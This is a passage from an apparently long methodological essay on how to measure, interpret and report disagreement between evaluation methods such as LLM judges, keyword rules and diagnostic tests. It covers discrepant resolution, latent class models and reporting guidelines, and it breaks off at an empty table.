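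*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether LLM judges change their verdicts when the prompt is reworded, separates refusals from unreadable outputs and excludes refusals from its main consistency score. Counting a refusal as a disagreement would imply that the judge had given two conflicting verdicts, and treating refusal as another verdict would give a perfect score to a judge that refused everything. To compare judges, *JudgeSense* recalculates each score on the items that all of them answered, and also reports a pessimistic figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. In the example above, counting refusals this way would put A and B at 22% instead of 2.5%, which shows how much the result depends on B's refusals.

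Restricting the comparison to shared cases shrinks the sample. If eight methods each fail to return a verdict on a different random 3% of cases, only about 78% of cases have all eight verdicts. Refusals are rarely random, so the remaining cases are probably easier than the full set.

Using different retry rules for different judges can also bias the comparison. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) runs Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chat models' answers, with different LLM judges. When a call returned no readable verdict, its code did not retry GPT-4.1 but did retry Gemini whenever a run resumed. The study also reran fourteen failed Claude prompts several days later. It never fills in missing verdicts, and it calculates rates only on prompts that are complete in every run involved. Without that restriction, the retry rules could have caused some of the difference between judges.

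When pairs of methods cover different numbers of cases, their average disagreement rate depends on how the pairs are weighted. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, points out that averaging the pairs' rates gives every pair equal weight, while pooling the comparisons gives more weight to pairs with more cases. If one pair disagrees on 10% of 1,000 cases and another on 40% of 50 cases, the average of the rates is 25% and the pooled rate is 11.4%.

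### Pairs with different pass rates

Because the gap between two methods' pass rates sets a minimum on their disagreement, ranking pairs by their raw counts partly ranks them by differences in strictness. Subtracting the gap leaves the disagreement that strictness can't account for. For Im's methods, with the rule's pass rate of about 77.3% inferred from the published figures, the results are:

| Pair | Disagreement | Gap in pass rates | Remainder |
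|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison and judge | 43.8% | 42.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Database comparison and rule | 23.9% | 23.9 points | 0.0 points |
| Judge and rule | 21.8% | 18.3 points | 3.5 points |

The judge and the rule have the lowest disagreement count but the largest remainder. The remainder is twice the number of disagreements in the less common direction, so it measures how much the two methods disagree in both directions.

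A small remainder doesn't show that two methods track the same property. A judge that passed every case would have a remainder of zero with every other method, because all its disputes would go the same way. Im's judge comes close to this, failing only 4.4% of runs. The remainder is most useful when both methods pass and fail a substantial share of cases. The odds ratio or a sample of disputed cases can then show whether the methods track the same property.

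### Testing many pairs

Nine methods form 36 pairs. If all nine had the same underlying pass rate and someone ran McNemar's test on each pair at the 5% level, about two of the 36 tests would be significant by chance. Because the pairs share methods, false positives tend to cluster. One method that passed a few too many cases by luck could appear to differ from several others.

Holm's correction is a common remedy for running many tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and it remains valid when the tests depend on one another. Im applied it to eight tests of whether safeguards that check an agent's database changes improved the agent's behaviour, covering two kinds of customer service, two agent models and two measures. In one test, only the run without safeguards was correct in 17 matched pairs, and only the run with them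 was correct in 4, which suggests that the safeguards did harm.

McNemar's test on those 21 pairs would give a p-value of about 0.005, and multiplying it by eight to correct for multiple tests would keep it below 0.05. But Im ran each task several times, so the 21 pairs aren't independent. A test that treated each task as a unit gave a p-value of 0.030, which Holm's correction raised to 0.240. Correcting only for repeated runs or only for multiple tests would have left the result apparently significant.

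Choosing the most striking pair after seeing the grid causes a similar problem even when no formal test is run. Suppose every pair among nine methods truly disagrees on 20% of cases, and the sample has 200 cases. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the highest of the 36 rates will often be around 25%. A report that singles out that pair will overstate its disagreement, and a fresh sample would probably show less.

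With thousands of cases, nearly every test may be significant, as all five of Young's were, so significance is little help in identifying which disagreements matter.

### Averaging the pairs

The average of the pairwise disagreement rates is easy to mistake for the share of disputed cases. For three pass/fail methods, the average is always two thirds of that share. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used three LLM judges to decide whether statements in privacy policies contradict each other. On its two collections, the average pairwise disagreement was about 11% and 12.5%, but the judges were not unanimous on 16.4% and 18.6% of cases. *Privacy Washing* calls the shares of unanimous cases and raw agreement "more interpretable" than its chance-corrected coefficients.

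The average also contains no more information than how evenly the votes split. On a case that m of k methods pass, the variance of the votes is m(k − m)/k², and m(k − m) of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs disagree. Kuncheva and Whitaker prove the resulting identity for classifiers that are right or wrong, and the same algebra works for pass and fail:

average vote variance = (k − 1) / (2k) × average pairwise disagreement

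In the ten-case table, the average pairwise disagreement is 26.7%, and the vote variance is a third of that, 0.089. Fleiss' kappa can be calculated from the average pairwise disagreement and the pooled pass rate. A study that reports all three measures as evidence of consistency is therefore mostly repeating the same information.

The average hides which methods disagree. Each of these panels has four methods, 100 cases, an average pairwise disagreement of 20% and a vote variance of 0.075:

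| | Two blocs | One odd method | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote pattern | A and B oppose C and D on 30 cases | D is alone on 40 cases | Each method is alone on 10 cases |
| Pairwise counts | 30 for four pairs, 0 for two | 40 for three pairs, 0 for three | 20 for all six pairs |
| Disputed cases | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Majority vote | Tied on 30 cases | Always the same as A | Overrules each method 10 times |

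In the panel with two blocs, neither has a majority, so the team should find out what divides them. In the panel with one odd method, A, B and C are duplicates, and the team should first check whether D is making mistakes or catching what the others miss. The grid of counts distinguishes all three panels, which the average can't do. The same imbalance explains why Kuncheva and Whitaker found groups of classifiers with the same average disagreement and individual accuracy but very different majority-vote accuracy.

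An average can also hide which judge was outvoted. In one collection in *Privacy Washing*, the panel initially confirmed 33 contradictions, 16 of them by 2–1 votes in which the Google model dissented. Replacing that model with a judge as lenient as the other two could have made nearly half the confirmations unanimous without changing how many there were.

Averaging pairwise values does little harm when the summary depends only weakly on which pairs are high and which are low. In Kohli's panel of nine LLM judges, the correlations between pairs of judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Yet their average gives 2.18 effective votes, almost the same as the 2.16 calculated from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The eigenvalue method doesn't assume that all pairs are alike.

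## Can the disputed cases alone show which method is right?

Many teams save effort by sending only the disputed cases, say 9 out of 220, to an expert whose verdicts they treat as correct. These verdicts show which method is right more often, but not how accurate either method is.

### What the disputed cases show

When two methods agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case affects both accuracies equally and cancels out of the difference. When method 1 is right on w1 of the disputed cases and method 2 on w2, then

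accuracy of method 1 − accuracy of method 2 = (w1 − w2) / N

where N counts all the cases, including the agreed ones.

The FDA's guidance gives reference-standard results for the 220 people in its prevalence example:

| New test | Established test | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
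| negative | negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test is right about 8 of the 9 disputed people, and the established test is right about 1. The new test's accuracy is therefore higher by 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points. This is fairly weak evidence about people outside the study, since two equally accurate tests would split nine disputes at least this unevenly about 4% of the time.

We can learn almost nothing about each test's accuracy from the nine disputes alone. The accuracies could be as high as 99.5% and 96.4%, if both tests were right about everyone they agreed on, or as low as 3.6% and 0.5%, if both were wrong about all of them. The gap is 3.2 points either way. Both tests are actually wrong about 7 of the people they agreed on, so their accuracies are 96.4% and 93.2%.

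The FDA says that resolving the disputes can show which test is right more often but not how much more often. That limit applies to the ratio of their errors. The established test was wrong in 8 of the disputed cases and the other in 1, but both were also wrong in 7 undisputed cases, so their total errors are 15 and 8. The disputed cases do give the exact difference in accuracy for these 220 people, which is 3.2 points, but that difference depends on who is in the group. With four times as many people without the condition, it would be 2.2 points.

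Agreed cases also cancel when there are three or more possible verdicts, but the reviewer then needs the option of rejecting both methods' verdicts.

To judge which method is right, a reviewer needs to see disputes in both directions. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, researchers used CT scans for what they called an exploratory check of 11 cases in which an AI system had flagged a fracture that the radiologist's report did not mention. This check could find fractures that the radiologist had missed, but not fractures that the AI had missed.

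Reviewing disagreements in both directions can reveal a lot about the disputed cases. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI system with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found that they differed on nodule presence, number, size or location in 546. A specialist who reviewed those 546 scans agreed with the original report in all but two. This is strong evidence against the AI's findings where they differed from the report, but the review would not have revealed a nodule that both had missed.

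### Treating agreed cases as correct

Problems arise when investigators correct the original table by replacing the established test's result with the reviewer's verdict wherever the methods differ, and leave every agreed case as it is. In the FDA's example, the corrected table has 45 people positive on both tests, 1 positive only on the established test and 174 negative on both. The new test's sensitivity then appears to be 45/46, or 97.8%.

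Its true sensitivity is 44/51, or 86.3%. The corrected table omits six people with the condition because both tests missed them, and it includes one healthy person because both tests were positive. The estimates below come from the same 220 people:

| What the new test is compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Established test | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| Established test, corrected on the disputed cases | 97.8% | 100% |
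| Reference standard for everyone | 86.3% | 99.4% |

The correction brought the specificity closer to the truth but moved the sensitivity further away.

Agreement also can't fall under this procedure, because corrections can turn disputes into agreements but never the reverse. Here it rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA points out that replacing the reviewer with a coin flip would also raise agreement. On average, nine coin flips would bring it to about 98%.

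The same problem affects the SynthAVE product labels, where any error that the panel of judges shared with the original label remained.

### The argument over discrepant resolution

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. It became common in evaluating tests that detect infections by amplifying DNA, especially tests for chlamydia. These tests were usually compared with cell culture, which rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. A new test that found those infections appeared to give false positives, so researchers retested the specimens that were positive only on the new test and reclassified the confirmed ones as infected.

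Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical example in which errors in the comparison method make a test's sensitivity appear to be 67.1% when it is really 98%.

Hadgu criticised discrepant resolution in *The Lancet* in 1996, and in February 1998 the FDA convened four of its advisory panels to discuss it. In the resulting guidance, the FDA calls it "a more complicated wrong solution" and tells companies not to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement from the corrected results.

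Green, Black and Johnson (1998) partly defended discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They found that, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, it biased the specificity estimate only slightly, and generally less than using culture alone did. They also found that the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

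Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people are infected. Culture detects 70% of infections, the new test detects 90% and gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people, and the two tests' errors are independent. A perfect third test checks everyone who is positive only on the new test.

- If culture never gives a false positive, comparing the new test with culture alone puts its specificity at 97.6%. Retesting corrects this to 99.0%, which is the true value. The sensitivity estimate is 92.8%, a little above the true 90%.
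- If culture gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people, 95 of them enter the table as infected. Nearly all of them are negative on the new test, so its estimated sensitivity falls to about 78%.

This estimate is poor, but it is still better than the 71% from culture alone. In the FDA's example, however, the correction made the sensitivity estimate worse. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that neither the corrected nor the uncorrected figures are always closer to the truth.

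Hadgu, in *Discrepant analysis* (1999), called the practice unscientific and disputed the claim that it gives nearly unbiased estimates of specificity. Lipman and Astles, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998), calculated that the bias usually makes tests look better than they are. The claim about specificity is reasonable when the condition is rare and the comparison method almost never gives a false positive. It is little help to a team that wants to know how many failures a method misses, because the reviewer never sees the failures that both methods miss.

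Some researchers still retest only the disputed cases, even though *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, describes the practice as typically not recommended. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers retested only the disputed specimens with a third test, then evaluated both original tests against the result that two of the three tests agreed on.

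*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) handles similar data better. A third test matched the new system on 55 of 86 disputed results and the established one on 31. The paper reports these counts but does not reclassify any result, because the third test could also be wrong. A tie-breaking LLM judge could also be wrong, and it may share errors with one of the original judges.

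### When the disputed cases don't settle an F1 ranking

Agreed cases cancel out of a difference in accuracy, but they don't cancel out of every measure. Evaluators who look for rare failures often use F1, which combines the share of a method's flags that are correct with the share of bad cases that it flags:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (cases that are truly positive + cases the method calls positive)

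A bad case that both methods flag raises both F1 scores, but usually by different amounts, because the methods flag different numbers of cases.

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten cases, four of which are truly positive. The methods disagree on three cases. Method 1 calls all three positive and method 2 calls all three negative, and only one is truly positive. On the other seven, both methods call three positive and four negative. Method 2 is therefore 10 points more accurate, but the F1 ranking depends on where the other three positives are:

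| Location of the other three positives | F1 of method 1 | F1 of method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the cases both call negative | 1/5 | 0 |
| Among the cases both call positive | 4/5 | 6/7 |

Whether the disputed labels settle the ranking depends on a short calculation. Let x1 be the number of cases that only method 1 calls positive, and t1 the number of those that are truly positive. Define x2 and t2 in the same way for method 2, and let n be the number of cases that both call positive. The unknowns are p, the number of true positives among the cases that both call positive, and q, the number among those that both call negative. The difference in F1 then has the same sign as

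S = K + D × q + E × p

where D = t1 − t2, E = D + x2 − x1, and K = D(t1 + t2 + n) + t1 × x2 − t2 × x1.

The lowest and highest values of S occur when p and q are each at one end of their ranges. If both values are positive, method 1 has the higher F1 however the agreed cases turn out, and if both are negative, method 2 does. If the lowest is negative and the highest positive, either method could be ahead. In the ten-case example, S = 4 + q − 2p, which ranges from −2 to 8. Knowing there are four positives in total narrows that range but doesn't settle the ranking. In the FDA's example, S = 199 + 4q + 3p, which is always positive, so the nine disputed people are enough to show that the new test has the higher F1.

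If both methods call the same number of cases positive, the labels of the disputed cases are always enough to rank the methods by F1. The method with more true positives among those cases has the higher F1, and if both have equally many, their scores are tied.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also tested how often the problem occurs in practice. They used 3,200 pairs of classifiers on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware, with 500 cases per test set. For each pair, they revealed the correct labels of the disputed cases and checked whether they could then choose a classifier that was certain to be no more than 0.01 behind the other in F1. They could do so for 79.5% of pairs on average across the 28 test sets not used in their pilot. For the other 20.5%, either classifier could still have been ahead by more than 0.01.

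Knowing the total number of positives raised the share to 89.5%. Calculating each classifier's range of possible F1 scores separately reduced it to 6.6%, because the best score for one classifier and the worst for the other may require different labels for the same cases on which the classifiers agree.

Labelling a few agreed cases usually removed the remaining doubt. There were 54.5 disputed cases per pair on average. With the best of three orders for labelling agreed cases, a choice within the 0.01 tolerance took 74.6 labels in total, and an exact ranking took 121.2. These guarantees assume correct labels and apply only to the cases in each test set, not to future ones.

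### Labelling a sample of the agreed cases

To estimate either method's accuracy, a team has to check some of the agreed cases. The FDA accepts a design that applies the reference standard to all the disputed cases and a random sample of the agreed ones. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to Meier (1998) and give formulas for the estimates and their standard errors.

Suppose that an LLM judge and a keyword rule each flag bad answers among 1,000. Reviewers label all 80 disputed answers, 30 of the 60 that both methods flag, and 86 of the 860 that both pass:

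| Judge | Rule | Answers | Labelled | Bad among the labelled | Weight | Estimated bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | 60 | 30 | 27 | 2 | 54 |
| flag | pass | 50 | 50 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| pass | flag | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| pass | pass | 860 | 86 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 196 | 74 | | 119 |

The weight is the number of answers in a row divided by the number labelled, so each labelled answer that both methods passed represents ten such answers. The judge caught an estimated 54 + 35 = 89 of the 119 bad answers, or 75%, and the rule caught 64, or 54%. Assuming that the methods were right whenever they agreed would put the judge's sensitivity at 95/105, or 90%. Pooling the 196 labelled answers without weights would give 62/74, or 84%, rather than 75%, because disputed answers are heavily overrepresented among them.

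The judge is about 94.9% accurate and the rule about 91.9%. The 3-point difference comes entirely from the disputed answers, where the judge is right on 55 and the rule on 25. Estimating each method's accuracy also requires the sampled answers on which the two agreed.

Most of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the bottom row. Finding two bad answers in a sample of 86 is consistent with about 6 to 70 bad answers among the 860, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 85%. Additional labels should therefore go to the answers that both methods passed.

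Sampling from all four combinations of results can still considerably reduce the number of third tests needed. Hawkins and colleagues construct an example with 3,000 specimens and apply a perfect third test to 200 from each combination. The new test's estimated sensitivity is 95.6%, compared with an apparent 90% when the imperfect established test is the standard. The 800 third tests give a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. Getting the same precision by validating the new test directly against the third test would have taken about 1,450 specimens.

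A team that needs only the ratio of two sensitivities can label every case that either method flags and skip the cases that both pass. In the FDA's example, this means checking 49 people instead of 220. The new test finds 44 people with the condition and the established test finds 40, so the new test's sensitivity is 1.1 times as high. Any people with the condition whom both tests missed would lower both sensitivities in the same proportion, so the ratio would stay the same.

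Reviewers should see the agreed and disputed cases in random order, without the methods' verdicts, because they may judge a case differently if they know it is disputed. The agreed cases they review also have to be a random sample. If reviewers pick the suspicious ones, the weighted results will overstate the errors among all agreed cases.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Sometimes nobody can supply a reference standard. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, review methods that can, under certain conditions, estimate error rates from imperfect results. The best-known method for several raters comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who wanted to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the patients' true condition. For pass/fail methods it works like this:

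1. Use the votes to give each case an initial probability of being bad. For example, start with two thirds if two of three methods flag it.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional labels, and calculate the share of bad cases and each method's rates of catching bad cases and flagging good ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each case's probability of being bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

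Suppose that the current estimate is that 20% of cases are bad, and the methods have these estimated rates:

| Method | Bad cases flagged | Good cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 5% |

A case that A and B flag and C passes has a 60% chance of being bad. The probability that a case is bad and gets these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0112, and the probability that it is good and gets them is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0076. If C caught 98% of bad cases instead of 90%, the chance that the case is bad would be 23%, and C's verdict would outweigh the other two.

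Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true class of each case is hidden. Multiplying the rates assumes that the methods' errors are independent once the truth is known, so if A misses a bad case, B is no more likely to miss it. Hawkins and colleagues say this assumption is usually "highly questionable". LLM judges clearly violate it, and Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method and similar ones barely improved on a majority vote.

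With three pass/fail methods, the data can't show that the assumption is wrong. The shares of the eight vote patterns must add up to 100%, so they provide only seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, which are the share of bad cases and two rates for each method, so no numbers are left over to test it. Two methods provide three numbers for five unknowns, so many solutions fit equally well. Four methods provide fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, which allows some checking.

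The following 1,000 cases have two very different explanations:

| A | B | C | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | flag | 245 |
| flag | flag | pass | 165 |
| flag | pass | flag | 45 |
| pass | flag | flag | 45 |
| flag | pass | pass | 45 |
| pass | flag | pass | 45 |
| pass | pass | flag | 165 |
| pass | pass | pass | 245 |

At least two explanations fit the table exactly. In the first, half the cases are bad, A and B are each right 90% of the time, C is right 60% of the time, and the three methods' errors are independent. In the second, C is always right, while A and B are each right 58% of the time and make the same mistake on 330 cases.

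Dawid and Skene's method would conclude that A and B are accurate, because it assumes that the methods' errors are independent. If A and B are similar LLM judges and C checks a database, C may well be the accurate method. The data are also consistent with every verdict being the wrong way round, so users have to assume that most of the methods do better than chance.

The FDA warns that different models can fit the data equally well and still give very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions. For the table above, estimates of C's accuracy would range from 60% to 100%.

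Models can allow some methods to share errors, but someone has to decide which ones. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* analyses four chlamydia tests and groups two of them because both amplify the bacterium's DNA, a reason that comes from biology rather than from the test results.

Labeling a few disputed cases can be more useful than building a more complicated model. A team could label ten of the 165 cases that A and B flag and C passes. About 98% of the 165 are bad if A and B are the accurate methods, and none are if C is always right. Disputed cases are very useful for choosing between explanations like these, but they aren't enough to measure any method's accuracy.

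### Limits from logic alone

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) avoids assumptions about how errors are distributed. Its starting point is that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, whereas two who agree completely could both be entirely right or entirely wrong.

For every possible total of correct answers of each type, the method calculates how well each expert could have done. Suppose an expert labels ten items, four as "a" and six as "b". Between zero and four of the "a" labels can be right, and between zero and six of the "b" labels, which gives 5 × 7 = 35 possible results. If we didn't know how many items the expert had given each label, there would be 286.

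Corrada-Emmanuel uses this to build an alarm that works without knowing the correct answers. A user sets a standard, for example that every judge must be right on more than half the cases of each type. The alarm sounds if no possible set of correct answers would let all the judges meet that standard.

The demonstration uses 25 comparisons between two models' answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark for LLM judges. The benchmark's creators preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and declared 3 ties. If 8 comparisons were truly ties, GPT-4 could have been right on at most 3 of them, which would fail the standard of more than half. But the alarm has to check all 351 ways the 25 correct verdicts could be divided among first, second and tie.

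Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds for any standard above 46%, but the published totals don't support such a low threshold. If the correct totals were 6, 15 and 4, the creators could have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Both would then have been right on at least two thirds of each type. No other totals allow a better result, so the alarm should sound only for a standard above two thirds.

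When two pass/fail methods have different pass rates, at least one of them must have an accuracy no higher than 1 minus the gap between those rates, on either the good cases or the bad ones. Im's database comparison and LLM judge have pass rates 42.2 points apart. So however correctness is defined, at least one of them is right on at most 57.8% of the good runs or at most 57.8% of the bad runs.

The limit doesn't show which method is wrong, or whether the errors are on the good or the bad cases. It is only an upper limit, so the true accuracy could be much lower. If two methods have the same pass rate, this calculation rules out nothing, even if they disagree on many cases.

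## How should disagreement between methods be reported?

Someone who reads a comparison of several methods should be able to recompute its figures and tell what each method measured. That requires the following information:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Each method's exact version, prompt, settings and date of use | A new prompt or model version is a new method and may give different verdicts |
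| What each method read | Methods with different inputs can disagree even if neither misjudged what it read |
| The property each method is meant to measure | Without it, readers can't tell an error from a difference in definition |
| Any component that two methods share | Shared components create agreement that confirms little |
| How the study chose its cases, and how many runs each task had | Agreement depends on the mixture of cases, and repeated runs are not independent |
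| Each method's missing verdicts, and the rule for handling them | Refusals and failures often fall on the hardest cases |
| Each method's pass rate | Pass rates limit how high or low agreement and kappa can be |
| The full vote-pattern table | Readers can compute any measure of agreement from it |
| For each pair, the disagreements in each direction | One-sided disagreement suggests that one method is stricter |
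| Confidence intervals | Another sample of cases would give somewhat different figures |
| Each method's self-agreement | Some of the disagreement may be instability |
| Whether the main conclusion or ranking changes with the method | Disagreement matters most when it would change a decision |

The vote-pattern table is the most useful item, but it grows quickly with the number of methods, so a file of the individual verdicts may be more practical. Young released such a file for all three classifiers of reasoning traces. The paper prints two-by-two tables for only one of the three pairs, so readers of the paper alone can't work out exactly how often the keyword patterns and the judge disagreed. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for studies in which language models screen papers for literature reviews, advises publishing the complete table for every model, dataset and prompt,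 and stating how the evaluation treats invalid outputs.

A model's name is not enough to identify an LLM judge. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gives access dates with its model identifiers and notes that providers' model names may later refer to different models.

If a method returns a score, readers also need the cutoff and the distribution of scores. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 configurations of LLM judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Answers that scored 7 or more out of 9 counted as acceptable. The average score from one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was only 0.12 points higher than the workers' average, but the share of answers it found acceptable was 17.3 percentage points higher because many of its scores were close to the cutoff.

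### Where existing guidelines differ

Two older guidelines from medicine cover much of the table. Besides the two-by-two table and a named direction of agreement, the FDA recommends printing the fraction beside each percentage, such as 490/500 beside 98.0%, to show how many cases it covers. It also recommends reporting how many subjects were planned, tested, analysed and omitted, and why the comparison method was chosen. Dropping unclear results will probably bias the estimates, so one option is to calculate every measure twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. The same approach works for an LLM judge's unreadable verdicts.

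The FDA also warns against comparing a test with a combination of methods that uses the test's own result. A study makes this mistake if it scores a judge against the majority vote of a panel that includes that judge.

Eight experts proposed the second guideline, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), in 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) reprints the 15 GRRAS items, which cover the raters in more detail than the FDA's guideline does, including the population they represent, their training, whether they worked independently and how many repeat ratings they made.

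Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) explain why the population of raters matters in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*. A study may concern particular raters, because only they do the job, or it may treat its raters as a sample from a wider group, which requires a different statistical model. For LLM judges, the equivalent question is whether the result applies to one named model or to LLM judges in general.

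Gerke and colleagues also describe a student who asked for statistical help only after collecting thousands of ratings of diseased arteries. Two raters had examined tissue samples and a third had examined images, but nobody had rated anything twice. The third rater's results seemed to differ systematically from the others', and as far as Gerke and colleagues know, the analysis of agreement was never published. They think two raters with repeat readings would have been better than three without.

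The two guidelines conflict over summary figures. GRRAS requires estimates of reliability and agreement with their uncertainty, and detailed results only "if possible". A study could therefore meet that requirement by reporting only a kappa and its confidence interval, although the FDA discourages relying on kappa or raw agreement alone. They differ partly because GRRAS covers raters of equal standing, for whom a symmetric measure makes sense, whereas the FDA's guidance covers a new test and a benchmark. Printing the full table lets readers calculate whichever measure suits their question, which avoids the conflict.

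Neither guideline covers prompts or model versions. A group that includes several of GRRAS's original developers is preparing a new version. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for the literature review that will inform it. The review excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new version may not cover LLM judges either.

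Some reporting guidelines for language models also lack a dedicated item for automated judges. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise clinical research, followed two reporting guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM, which covers medical studies of language models. Neither had such an item, so the paper describes its judge model, prompt and the agreement between judges separately. GUIDE-LLM, a newer checklist for behavioural science, does cover LLMs used as evaluators, according to the copy in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). It has items for the model's identity, settings, prompt text and validation.

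Current practice falls well short of any of these lists. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual research. Fifteen relied on a single family of judge models, and eight reported no direct check of the judge. One paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. A study should therefore report whether it validated its judge and on which kinds of cases.

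### Does a range inform readers?

Young recommends replacing single figures with a range, such as "69.7%–82.6% depending on classifier stringency". A reader who sees both figures won't treat either as a fixed property of the models. The range is also cheap to produce, since the judge cost only $48.99 for all 10,276 traces.

The proposal fits poorly with Young's own explanation of the disagreement. Young says that a range communicates "inherent measurement uncertainty", but also attributes the gap between the classifiers to a difference in constructs, not measurement error. If the classifiers measure different properties, the figures between 69.7% and 82.6% are not estimates of anything. It would be more informative to report that 74.4% of traces mentioned the hint, according to keyword patterns, and that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7%, according to the judge. The pipeline's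 82.6% is harder to label because it mixes the two properties.

A range of rates also understates how often the methods disagree about individual cases. By Young's counts, the pipeline and the judge both called 62.7% of traces faithful, and at least one of them did so for 89.6%. They therefore disagreed on 26.9% of traces, which is twice the width of the published range.

The width of a range depends on which methods a study includes, and adding a method never narrows it. Across Lyu and Thompson's 33 judge configurations, the share of answers judged acceptable ran from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Such a range is accurate but of little use to someone who wants to know how many answers are acceptable. A study with two similar judges might report a narrow range that is further from the workers' figure.

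The FDA's advice to report a range of accuracy estimates from different statistical models is easier to defend. Those models all estimate the same unknown quantity under different assumptions, so the range shows how much the assumptions matter. A range across methods is similarly informative if the methods are meant to measure one property and the study explains why it chose them. Otherwise, separate, labeled figures are better.

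Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give nearly the opposite advice. They treat human verdicts as the truth and convert the judge's pass rate into a single corrected figure:

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the judge passes 60% of answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the test set and the smaller set of human-labelled cases used to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

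This method works well when humans can settle what counts as correct and the judge's error rates stay the same across the cases. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) gives an example where the second condition fails. It tested a prompt that tells medical chatbots to list missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis when information is insufficient. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 49.3% of answers as overconfident with an ordinary prompt and 24.7% with the new one. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the reduction was only 13.1 points.

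Physicians who reviewed a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts found that GPT-5.4-nano had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%. With those figures, the formula gives a corrected rate of about 8% for the ordinary prompt and −37% for the new one. A negative rate is impossible, so the judge must have raised false alarms less often on answers to the new prompt than in the physicians' sample. A study that compares two conditions should therefore check the judge's errors in each.

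Afrasyab recommends reporting the direction and relative size of such effects without treating the absolute rates as calibrated. Both judges agree on the direction of the main result. But they disagree on direction in a smaller test with contradictory evidence, where the new prompt seemed to make Gemini 3.5 Flash worse according to one judge and better according to the other.

The two judges differed on 1,162 of 3,534 answers, and in 1,147 of those only GPT-5.4-nano flagged the answer. Two physicians agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 of these that they could assess. Readers learn much more from those counts than from a statement that the reduction was between 13.1 and 24.7 points.

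### A worked report

Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if fewer than 15% of its answers to difficult prompts are harmful. Three methods check the same 1,000 answers, one for each prompt. K is a keyword rule that flags an answer containing any phrase on a fixed list. J is an LLM judge that decides whether the answer would help someone cause harm. H is a trained reviewer who applies the same definition as J without seeing the other verdicts. The company also runs J a second time, and 980 of its verdicts stay the same.

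| K | J | H | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
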